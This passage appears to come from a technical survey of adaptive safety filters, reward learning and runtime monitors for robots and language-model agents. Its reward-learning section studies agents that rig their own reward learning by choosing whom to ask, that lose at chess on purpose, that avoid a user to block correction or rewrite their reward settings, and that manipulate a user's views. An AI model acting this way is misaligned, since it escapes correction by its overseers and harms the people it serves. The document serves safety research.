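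After an alarm, the last non-empty set can't be trusted because the data have contradicted it. One option is to discard everything and restart from the initial range, but Howard and colleagues point out that an estimate can then go from very precise to almost uninformative in a single step. Monotone filter designs exist to prevent this kind of update, because the system may be in a state from which no plan works for the whole initial range.

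The safest immediate response is usually the fallback that depends least on the learned estimates, which for the train means braking as hard as possible. Engineers can then check whether the new data fit the initial range. A rate of 0.6 fits, so learning can restart from that range. If the rate is 0.4, the initial range was too narrow for wet rails. If the parameters are expected to vary, the filter needs bounds that can widen again. *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (2025) uses such bounds and predicts how they will evolve over the planning horizon.

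The timing of the alarm matters as much as the response. Only braking shows how well a train's brakes work. If the train first brakes 250 m from the stopping point, the wet rails become apparent when it already needs 500 m to stop. A two-second brake test 600 m from that point would reveal them while there was still room to stop.

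## Safety filters for environments that keep changing

A filter that can only tighten its bounds cannot respond well to a change such as wet rails. If the bounds can widen again, the system's current state can drop out of the safe set, so something else has to protect the system between a change and the filter's response to it.

### Checking the old safe set against new data

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) presents a drone safety filter that keeps testing the model used to compute its safe set. The model combines known physics with an unknown disturbance, such as wind, that depends on the drone's state. A Gaussian process estimates the disturbance from flight data and gives, for each state, a range that contains it with 95% probability.

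The software then solves a game in which a controller tries to keep the drone off the floor and ceiling while an opponent chooses the worst disturbance within the range. The solution gives each state a safety value V, the smallest margin to the limits that would occur if both sides played perfectly. States where V is at least 0 form the safe set. The drone follows its learning controller inside this set, but a backup controller takes over at the edge and steers towards higher V.

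Solving the game takes seconds or minutes. Meanwhile, the software adds each new measurement to the Gaussian process and recalculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies inside the old range. This probability starts at 95%, and if it falls below a chosen threshold, the backup controller takes over early. Suppose the old model predicted a disturbance of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², so the range runs from −1.96 to 1.96. If new measurements move the prediction to 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the probability drops to 83%. With a threshold of 90%, the backup controller would take over, even though the most likely value is still inside the range.

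By itself, this check guarantees only that the backup controller can keep V from falling at the current state, with a probability at least equal to the confidence. The levels of V, like the nested safe sets of Herbert and colleagues, offer a stronger guarantee. If the range is right at every state where V has some non-negative value, the backup controller can stop the drone from ever crossing that level. A filter could therefore calculate the probability that such a level lies between the drone and danger, and intervene when that probability gets too low. This would protect the rest of the flight with a chosen probability, but the calculation involves every state on a level, and the available methods could handle only about 25 states at once. The researchers used the simpler check in their flights.

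In one flight, the drone began with a cautious disturbance range of ±1.5 m/s². After 10 seconds, the software fitted its first model and spent about 2 seconds computing a new safe set. This set was too large because the model was based on too little data, not because the air had changed. As the measured disturbances approached the edge of the new range, confidence in the model fell, and the backup controller kept the drone away from the ground until a model based on 20 seconds of data replaced the first one.

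In another test, the researchers did change the environment, by switching on a fan about 45 seconds into the flight. The drone repeatedly hit the ground without the check, but with it the drone stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight, although the software never recomputed the safe set.

The check reacts the same way to a poor estimate and a changed environment. But after a real change, the old data distort the next model. Suppose 100 old measurements at one spot averaged 0, each with an error of standard deviation 1, and the true disturbance has since risen to 3. After ten new measurements, the combined average is only 0.27, and the recomputed range is about 0.09 to 0.46. The confidence returns to 95% because the range is computed to have that confidence, although the true value is far outside it. For slowly changing conditions, Fisac and colleagues suggest making time an input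 to the Gaussian process, so that older measurements count for less.

*Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) computes the same kind of safety values from an approximate model. Its filter becomes more conservative where the model differs from the real robot in ways that affect safety. In a test of the filter, a small wheeled robot called the Turtlebot 2 learned in the real world with minimal human intervention.

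Recomputing the safe set is also getting faster. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor inside the robot's control loop. The robot still has to collect data about the new conditions before it can recompute the set.

### Inferring the new conditions from recent steps

As with the dry and waxed floors, the software can react faster if it has prepared for the possible conditions in advance. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, varied gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping between episodes without telling the agent. Their shield predicts the next state with a function encoder, a weighted sum of k neural networks:

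ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

The researchers trained the networks g beforehand on 1,000 episodes and then froze them. During operation, only the weights b change. The software fits them to recent transitions by least squares, so a short list of numbers describes the current conditions, and the policy receives the same list as an input. At each step, the shield works as follows:

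1. If the robot is further from every hazard than it could move in one step, the shield lets the policy act.
2. Otherwise, it draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
3. It scores each action by its predicted distance from the hazards minus an error margin based on recent prediction errors.
4. It picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest score.

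For example, if an action should leave the robot 0.5 m from an obstacle and the error margin is 0.2 m, the score is 0.3 and the shield permits the action. If the floor becomes slippery and poor predictions raise the margin to 0.6 m, the shield blocks the same action.

Kwon and colleagues bound the long-run share of unsafe steps by δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the rate at which predictions miss by more than the margin allows, and ε accounts for steps at which the shield cannot choose a safe action. With δ = 2%, the target in their experiments, and ε = 5%, the bound is 6.9%. The method does not limit ε. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, so a fast robot may reach a state where every action is unsafe.

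The experiments covered two simulated robots with four tasks each. The hidden parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the hardest tests, which also had more obstacles. Although six competing algorithms were given the true parameters, the shield, combined with training that discouraged risky actions, consistently came close to the best combination of high reward and few violations. It increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%. The tests show that the shield can identify an unfamiliar environment whose parameters stay constant within each episode, but not how it responds when they change partway through, such as when friction drops during a turn.

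AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, tested changes of that kind. Their filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states, such as the distance to an obstacle. In the simplest case, it requires that

h(next state) ≥ (1 − c) h(current state)

With c = 0.1, a drone 1 m from an obstacle may come no closer than 0.9 m in the next step. Whether an action meets this condition depends on the dynamics, so the filter uses a bank of candidate models. It computes each model's total squared prediction error over the last few steps and retains every model whose error is within a set tolerance of the lowest. It then finds the actions that meet the condition under all the retained models and applies the one closest to the proposed action.

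The train from the previous section shows how this works. Suppose the bank contains braking rates of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m/s², the window holds five readings, and rain cuts the true rate from 0.8 to 0.4. If the readings are exact, the filter responds like this:

| Readings since the rain began | Total error for 0.4 | For 0.6 | For 0.8 | Lowest rate retained, tolerance 0 | Lowest rate retained, tolerance 0.3 |
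|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With no tolerance, the filter takes four readings to allow for the true rate. With a tolerance of 0.3, it takes two. The filter would have needed a tolerance of 0.8 to be already allowing for a rate of 0.4 when the rain began, but that tolerance keeps the whole bank, so the train always brakes as if the rails were wet.

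AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the filter meets the true safety condition at every step under several assumptions. The bank must always contain a model at least as pessimistic about safety as the true dynamics, and the tolerance must be large enough for the filter to retain that model. Some available action must satisfy the safety condition under all the retained models. If actions take several steps to affect h, changes in the environment must also not invalidate the intermediate conditions used in the proof. The filter cannot check during operation whether its tolerance is large enough, so the researchers chose it by experiment.

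In simulation, a drone carrying an unknown payload flew down through five narrow gates while the wind abruptly reversed three times. The filter, with 11,341 models and a window of 0.1 seconds, brought it safely to the goal from all 26 random starting points. Three competing adaptive methods succeeded in 62% to 88% of runs. With a filter that planned for the worst case, the drone avoided collisions only because it climbed out of the test area almost at once. Larger tolerances increased the drone's median closest distance to the obstacles from 16.7 cm to 26.7 cm.

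The experiment somewhat favoured the new filter. The adaptive competitors did not model how the payload changed the drone's response to its controls. Before each of their collisions, no action met all the conditions, so the software sent the drone the unfiltered command. With 26 successes in 26 runs, the new filter's failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. The bank also covered winds almost five times as strong as the real one, so the experiment did not test a change beyond the bank's range.

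The researchers then flew a small Crazyflie drone past an obstacle while a fan pushed it sideways. With a filter using 250,000 models, the drone completed eight flights without a violation. A filter with a fixed model failed in six of eight. In another test, the drone stayed safe while carrying a payload that swung on a rope, which the researchers then cut in flight. All the tests on real robots used zero tolerance, where the proof applies only if the best-fitting model is pessimistic enough, so the flights are experimental evidence and don't demonstrate the guarantee.

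### Adjusting the margin from observed errors

Robots that steer by camera often have no explicit list of possible dynamics. Instead, a neural network estimates how safe each action is, and the filter switches to a backup policy when the estimate falls below a fixed threshold. This threshold becomes unreliable when the surroundings differ from the training data. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adds a margin to the threshold and adjusts it after every step.

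Once the next camera image arrives, their filter recalculates the safety of the last action and records how much the original estimate was too high, or zero if it was not. It sets the margin so that a share αₜ of the recorded overestimates exceeds it. A new overestimate larger than the margin counts as an error, and the filter updates the share:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + ρ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and ρ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 5% and ρ = 0.05, each correct step raises αₜ by 0.0025, which tends to shrink the margin. Each error lowers αₜ by 0.0475, which tends to widen it. If αₜ starts at 5%, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most 7% after 1,000 steps and 5.2% after 10,000, however the environment changes.

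But this guarantee covers only the average. An error rate of 5% over 1,000 steps allows 50 errors, and they can all come in a row just after a change. The update rule can make such a run more likely. Suppose the estimates are never too high for the first 950 steps. Without a cap, αₜ climbs to 2.425 and the margin is zero. If the environment then changes so that every estimate is too high, the margin stays at zero until the 50th error. The error rate is then exactly 5%, which meets the filter's target. Capping αₜ at 1 would cut the delay to 21 errors.

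A state can be less safe than predicted without being dangerous, so an error in this sense is not necessarily a collision. More seriously, the recalculated safety value comes from the same network as the original estimate, so a danger that the network misses both times is not counted as an error. Huriot and colleagues describe their guarantee as soft and do not certify that the backup policy is safe. In two simulated driving tasks, their filter led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

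### Widening the range after a known change

Engineers know about some changes in advance because they make them. On a test bench for car brakes, Lützow and colleagues doubled a setting in the software that controls brake pressure and recorded one braking run. The pressure rose faster than before, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds it left the range the old model predicted.

They then enlarged the model's uncertainty set to cover the new run. This raised the error limit from 1.30 to 1.71 for the pressure build-up and from 0.27 to 0.73 for the braking torque. Because they had only one new run, they set the factor λ to 0.99, which gives the old data nearly full weight. With this value, each update can shrink the old uncertainty set by at most 1%, so halving it would take at least 69 updates.

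The enlarged range covers the new run by construction, which says little about the next one. For a model with n fitted limits and m test runs, the average probability of covering another run is at least:

1 − n / (m + 1)

With six limits and six runs, the original model had a guaranteed probability of only 14%. Reaching 95% would take 119 runs, all under conditions comparable to those of future runs. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees need far more data than they collected.

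Their method supports design and testing, but a safety filter could use the same range, ideally widened while the car is parked.

### What each guarantee allows

| Design | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AL-Sunni and colleagues | The safety condition holds at every step | The filter retains a pessimistic enough model, and a suitable action exists |
| Fisac and colleagues, checking a whole level of V | The drone stays safe for the rest of the flight, with a chosen probability | The Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly |
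| Fisac and colleagues, checking the current state | The backup controller keeps V from falling at that state, with a chosen probability | The same |
| Kwon and colleagues | A limit on the long-run share of unsafe steps | Prediction errors stay within the margin at the stated rate |
| Huriot and colleagues | A limit on the long-run share of errors | None on how the environment changes, but only errors the network can detect count |
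| Lützow and colleagues | The model covers a new test run, with a stated average probability | Enough comparable runs since the change |

A 95% guarantee that a whole run is free of errors is much stricter than a 5% average error rate. Over 100 runs of 1,000 steps each, the first allows errors in about five runs, while the second allows 50 errors in every run. The difference matters for a train, where a single error at the wrong moment can cause an accident.

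The stronger guarantees also require more assumptions. If a bank of models leaves out the new conditions, it provides no guarantee at any step. A guarantee on the long-run average holds however the environment changes, because it allows errors while the filter adjusts.

### The delay before a filter can react

Suppose two railway lines behave identically until noon, when rain starts on one of them. Until the measurements from the two lines differ, any filter that relies on them permits the same actions on both, so the train on the wet line is sure to stay safe only if those actions are safe on wet rails. A rain gauge would reveal the difference sooner by detecting the rain before the train has to brake, but the gauge has a delay too.

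Safety during the delay therefore depends on a limit, set beforehand, on how fast or how far conditions can change. Suppose a train's brakes currently decelerate it at 0.8 m/s², enough to stop from 20 m/s in 250 m. If that deceleration could drop to 0.5 m/s² at any moment, the filter must always allow 400 m, even just after a measurement of 0.8. If it can fall by at most 0.01 m/s² a minute and the train makes an accurate brake test every ten minutes, the filter can assume at least 0.7 m/s² and allow 286 m. Learning is useful in the second case because the brakes cannot change much between tests.

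Each design with a guarantee for individual steps contains such a limit somewhere. AL-Sunni and colleagues build it into the range of their bank. Kwon and colleagues assume a maximum movement per step, which is what lets their shield ignore distant hazards. Fisac and colleagues assume that the disturbance varies smoothly from place to place, and calculate how long the model is certain to remain reliable:

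time = m / ((L₁ + L₂) × C)

Here m is how far the disturbance lies inside its range, L₁ and L₂ are the fastest rates at which the disturbance and the range can vary with the state, and C is the fastest rate at which the state can change. If m is 0.5 m/s², L₁ and L₂ are 1 and 0.5 m/s² per metre, and C is 2 m/s, the model stays valid for 0.17 seconds.

This formula does not cover the fan, because switching it on changed the disturbance at a given place from one moment to the next. The drone probably survived because the fan stood on the ground and its effect weakened with height, so the drone met a mild disturbance before a dangerous one. If the researchers had switched on a much stronger fan while the drone was hovering just above the floor, the same check might have raised the alarm too late.

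When nobody can justify a tight limit on change, the system can still keep a larger safety margin. At 10 m/s, the train stops within 125 m even if the braking rate has fallen to 0.4 m/s², so slowing to this speed until the next brake test protects the train against rain that the filter has not yet detected.

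## When the agent can influence the reward it learns

Most of the filters described so far start from a fixed list of failures, such as a fall or a collision, and learn only how likely each one is. Some systems also learn what to aim for or avoid, usually from people's answers, ratings or corrections. If the warehouse robot underestimates p, it falls more often than it expected and loses reward, so a wrong transition model works against it. But a wrong reward model can raise the agent's score, because the score is calculated from that model. If a supervisor's answer can switch the robot to an easier goal, the robot's best plan may include influencing that answer to get a higher score.

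### Learning a reward and choosing one

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when this can happen. In their framework, an agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The complete record is a history h, and a reward function R gives every complete history a number. A reward-learning process ρ gives each candidate reward function a probability that depends on the history:

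P(R | h, ρ)

The agent picks the policy π with the highest average reward, as judged by the reward function it ends up with:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

The first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The agent's actions shape h, which determines both how well the agent did, through R(h), and what counts as doing well, through P(R | h, ρ).

A process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the agent's goal depends on whether a coin shows heads or tails. Looking at the coin makes the agent certain of its goal, but before it looks, the expected reward function is an equal mix of the two goals, and choosing to look doesn't change that. If the agent can turn the coin over, it can choose its goal,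 so the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. If P(R | μ) is the probability that R is right in environment μ, then:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Learning the reward then means working out which environment the agent is in.

### A child asks for career advice

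In the paper's main example, a child will become either a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. The child asks one parent, whose answer decides the career. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents are likely to say.

| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | From asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with equal chances of either career | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
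| Each answer is an independent coin toss | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the same fact about which career is right. If their answers are independent, the child cannot make banking more likely on average by choosing whom to ask, but no fact about the world determines the right career. For example, if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the right career depends on which parent the child asks. A child who knows about the disagreement in advance can therefore choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

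The child still asks the mother even if doing so reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking her leaves the child worse off under either function, since a banker gets 9 instead of 10 and a doctor gets 0 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts such a certain loss. With any riggable process, the agent will accept one for some choice of the reward functions being learned.

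### Unriggable processes can still go wrong

In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this, so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward is for white winning, so the expected reward function stays the same and the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and plays to lose.

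By the main theorem, every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same observation probabilities and the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same best policy.

The counterpart can be strange. For the child whose parents answer independently, the construction uses 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, or 14.5, if both parents would say banker. If they would disagree, it uses half of each, or 5.5. Once the mother has said banker, these two cases are equally likely and average to the banker's reward of 10, as they should, although neither parent proposed either mixture. The chess process also has a counterpart, under which the best policy is still to lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process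 therefore learns about something outside the agent's control, but that may not be what its designers intended it to learn about.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a follow-up post from 2021, adds that processes that are unriggable but not uninfluenceable are fragile. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and now thinks there is a 70% chance she will say banker, while the chance that the father will say it is still 50%. Asking her is now worth 7.3 and asking him 5.5, so the process has become riggable. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would change the forecast of both parents' answers by the same amount.

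New abilities can have the same effect as new information. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns rewards by granting access to users who type the right password. This works even if the bot can ask users for their passwords. But if it can send them any message, its best strategy is to tell everyone the password and then let them in. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal in which a neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with its user and environment. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. An agent that talks to the user would supply some of the network's input, so it could potentially rig this reward too.

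Making a procedure more careful can also make it riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, imagines an AI that must find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one truthful and one a liar. Asking a guard at random and believing the answer is an unriggable procedure, though it may teach the AI the wrong thing. Finding out for certain which guard is truthful, and only then asking, is more careful but riggable. If death is easier to provide and the truthful guard would probably say cake, the AI can stop investigating just before it is certain.

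A reader objects in a comment on the post that even the stronger property does not protect people from the agent. For example, a fixed reward function that counts a teacher's smiles is uninfluenceable, but an agent that maximises it has a reason to drug the teacher.

### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that the process would have produced under that policy:

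P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on what the agent actually does. The paper's example is a reward function written on a note in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward function that was in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot change its goal. If it must maximise the one that will be there in an hour, it can choose its own goal by writing a new note. If it must maximise the one that would have been there had nobody switched it on, it can still write a new note, but doing so does not change its goal.

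The researchers tested the remedy with Q-learning in a grid of 12 squares. The father stands one step from the start, and the mother stands two steps away in the opposite direction. A pile of money and a stethoscope are also one step from the start. The money is worth 10 to a banker, and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and reaching either object ends the episode. Until the standard agent asks a parent, its reward function is an equal mixture of the banker's and the doctor's. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct in the scoring. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy, which the researchers estimated by training each agent 1,000 times.

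| What the parents say | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own measure | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
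| The same answer, either career equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could have predicted, because the money is worth the full 10 only after the agent hears it. In the second case, the agent avoids both parents because either would tell it to become a doctor, and the money is still worth half as long as it hasn't asked.

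The loss in the third case depends on the default policy. If the default had been to ask the father, the standard agent would have been right to obey him. But in the second case, the agent fails by either parent's standard when it refuses to ask. The grid is simple enough to solve by hand, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't show how often larger systems would behave this way.

### When the filter learns what counts as harm

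A safety filter can have the same problem if it learns its definition of harm. Suppose a crossing of the warehouse's short route ends safely at the bench with probability 90%, with a bump against the railing with probability 7%, and with a fall with probability 3%. The filter adds up the probabilities of the harmful outcomes:

risk(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) × harm(s′)

Here harm(s′) is 1 if the learned model classes the outcome as harmful and 0 if not. If only falls count as harmful, the risk is 3%, and a filter with a 5% limit allows the route. If the model learns from supervisors' ratings that bumps damage the parcels, the risk becomes 10% and the filter blocks the route, although the stairs and the transition model have not changed. If the model learned from a bad batch of ratings that both falls and bumps were harmless, the calculated risk would be zero. Confidence sequences and robust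 shields cannot detect this error, because they bound the probability of an outcome but do not check whether it is classed correctly.

The robot may also be able to influence the classification. Suppose its rewards favour the short route, and the day supervisor considers bumps harmless but the night supervisor does not. If the robot can choose whom to ask, its best plan is to ask the day supervisor, just as the child asks the mother. This can happen even if the robot's own reward function is fixed and correct, because a more lenient filter is enough to raise its score. And if bumps count as harmless until somebody objects, the robot does better by crossing when nobody is watching.

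### Letting people redefine harm during operation

People often have good reasons to change the definition of failure. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of places to avoid that a floor plan would not show, such as an expensive rug or an area behind caution tape. In the paper's system, a person tells the robot what to avoid, and a vision-language model, which links words to images, finds it in the camera picture. The software adds that area to the set of failures and recomputes the safe set, starting from the old one to save time.

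In two simulated homes and on a real robot, only the full system avoided both the physical obstacles and the areas people had named. The size of the forbidden area depended on the wording. In a simulated home gym, "floormat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size. An update took 3 seconds, and when the instruction came 12 seconds into the run, it was too late for the robot to avoid the area completely, so it could only leave as fast as possible. Each instruction can only shrink the safe set, so this design lacks the protection of filters whose safe sets never shrink.

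*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids recomputing the filter by training one in advance for many definitions of what to avoid. The user supplies a picture of an outcome to avoid, and the filter keeps the system away from states that look too similar. A set of labelled examples determines the similarity threshold. In a simulated driving task, the labels put the edge of the forbidden area 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres from its centre. Without retraining, the car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively.

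The flexibility did not noticeably weaken the filter. From starting points where the car could stay safe, the filter's backup policy succeeded in 92.4% of runs, compared with 90.8% for a similar filter trained for a single forbidden area. On a real robot arm sweeping objects across a table, the new filter also recognised a forbidden area that lay between two areas fixed filters had learned, while none of the fixed filters flagged it. But Agrawal and colleagues assume that the picture resembles the training images, so the filter may not handle a new kind of harm.

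In both systems, the person chooses the definition, and nothing trains the robot to influence that choice. A planner that learned how people respond might find ways to influence it, such as keeping a spill out of the camera's view. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable.

### Fixed and revisable definitions

A fixed definition prevents the agent from persuading anyone to weaken the filter, and engineers can test the filter before use. But it also preserves the designers' mistakes, and some agents will try to stop those mistakes from being corrected. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows this in a grid where an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. The user corrects the error if the agent passes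 by, and the agent can also reach the settings and change them itself.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| It judges the future by its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It judges the future by its current reward function and plans as if that function will never change | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
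| It treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact | Visits the user first, then collects diamonds |
| It uses the counterfactual remedy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The last two agents can prepare for a correction, but they may ignore one. The agent that treats the intended reward as a fact relies on its designers' assumptions about how people express what they want. If these assumptions are wrong, it may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the default policy. This is a problem for safety because people often notice a missing rule only after the agent has done something unexpected. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining such learning with the third agent's indifference to change, so that the user can still replace the learning process itself.

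People's standards may also change. A warehouse may tighten its definition of harm because managers have explained an old rule better, in which case the standard never changed and the old ratings were poor evidence of it. It may do so because fragile goods have arrived, in which case the old ratings were good evidence of a standard that no longer applies. Or the robot may have altered what its supervisors are used to, which makes the new ratings suspect.

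Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyse the third case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their example, an AI can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first values this at −100 per step, but once exposed he values it at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. An AI that maximises only his initial ratings avoids this, but if Bob is already a believer when it learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer even if he later changes his mind.

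Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious. The strictest objective allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition.

A safety filter can partly address this by treating new bans differently from the removal of existing ones. Anyone in the warehouse could ban the robot from an area immediately, but lifting a ban would require a review between shifts. The robot would choose neither the reviewers nor the trips they use, so it could loosen its filter only by influencing the review. However, a mistaken ban, such as one covering four times the intended area, would stay in force until the next review. An immediate ban is also risky if the robot is already inside the area,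 so the filter needs a safe way out before the ban takes effect.

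## Learned models used to guard language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step of a task, such as running code, moving a file or sending an email, and carries it out through software tools. Engineers can guard such an agent like the warehouse robot, by recording what happens, estimating probabilities and intervening when the estimated risk is too high. The warehouse model described only how the building responds to the robot, but many models of language-model agents also describe how the agent behaves. Such a model can become outdated when the agent is upgraded, even if the agent's environment stays the same.

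### From recorded runs to a Markov chain

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Their monitor reduces each moment of a run to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The software counts the transitions between states in recorded runs and estimates their probabilities:

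P̂(s′ | s) = (N(s, s′) + 1) / (N(s) + k)

Here N(s, s′) is the number of moves from s to s′, N(s) is the total number of moves from s, and k is the number of next states that an expert considers possible. The added 1 acts as a weak prior.

The model is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without actions, so each transition probability combines how the agent tends to act with how the environment responds. At each step, the monitor computes the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold. In the paper's example, the probability is 86% and the threshold is 90%, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's instructions, and the agent can turn off the stove before it leaves. A stricter version of the monitor stops the agent instead of warning it.

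Wang and colleagues tested both versions on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and 30 recorded runs per task.

| Monitor | Unsafe rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warns the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stops the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stops the agent below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
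| Stops the agent below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |

The strictest monitor prevented nearly all violations but kept the agent from doing most of its work. Warning the agent at 90% was safer and more productive than stopping it at 50%.

The same method also monitored a self-driving system that contains no language model. It raised an alarm before the violation in all seven test scenarios. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. The shortest warning is useless because the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to do its calculation. With a threshold of 70%, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but the extra time has little value because the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

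Thirty runs are far too few for a guarantee. The household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to predict the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A program that collects runs until it meets such a bound must also account for checking the bound repeatedly. More runs will not correct the error from leaving out a relevant question, such as whether a pan is on the stove.

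The chain is fixed. Wang and colleagues collect all the runs before deployment and leave online updating to future work. Fixing the chain makes the monitor faster, because the software can calculate the risk for every state in advance and store the results in a table. Looking up a risk takes less than 50 milliseconds, compared with 430 milliseconds for calculating it. If the chain were updated online, the software would have to recalculate the table after each update.

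### Revising the model while the agent works

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that updates its model during operation. The model is an MDP whose actions are the agent's tool calls. After each call, the monitor adds the transition to its counts, and a background process periodically recomputes quantities such as the highest achievable probability of success. If one of these quantities crosses a threshold, the monitor can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

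Koohestani built a working prototype and connected it to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. The paper shows that such a monitor is feasible, but reports no figures for failures prevented, warning times or false alarms. It lists choosing states automatically, rechecking faster after small updates, and supporting several interacting agents as future work. It also mentions learning methods for non-stationary environments, but the learner it describes uses plain observed frequencies, which weight old and new runs equally.

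A follow-up, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), derives the states from the agent's logs. It repeatedly picks the yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent has written any files yet, whose answer best predicts the agent's next tool call. The software rebuilds the model periodically and keeps the original logs, so it can recount the transitions if the states change.

In a test with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 abnormal sequences of file operations, the software detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual mix of reading and writing. It also raised many false alarms about the mix, probably because some states combined different kinds of behaviour. Koohestani and colleagues have designed a step that would split such states but have not finished implementing it.

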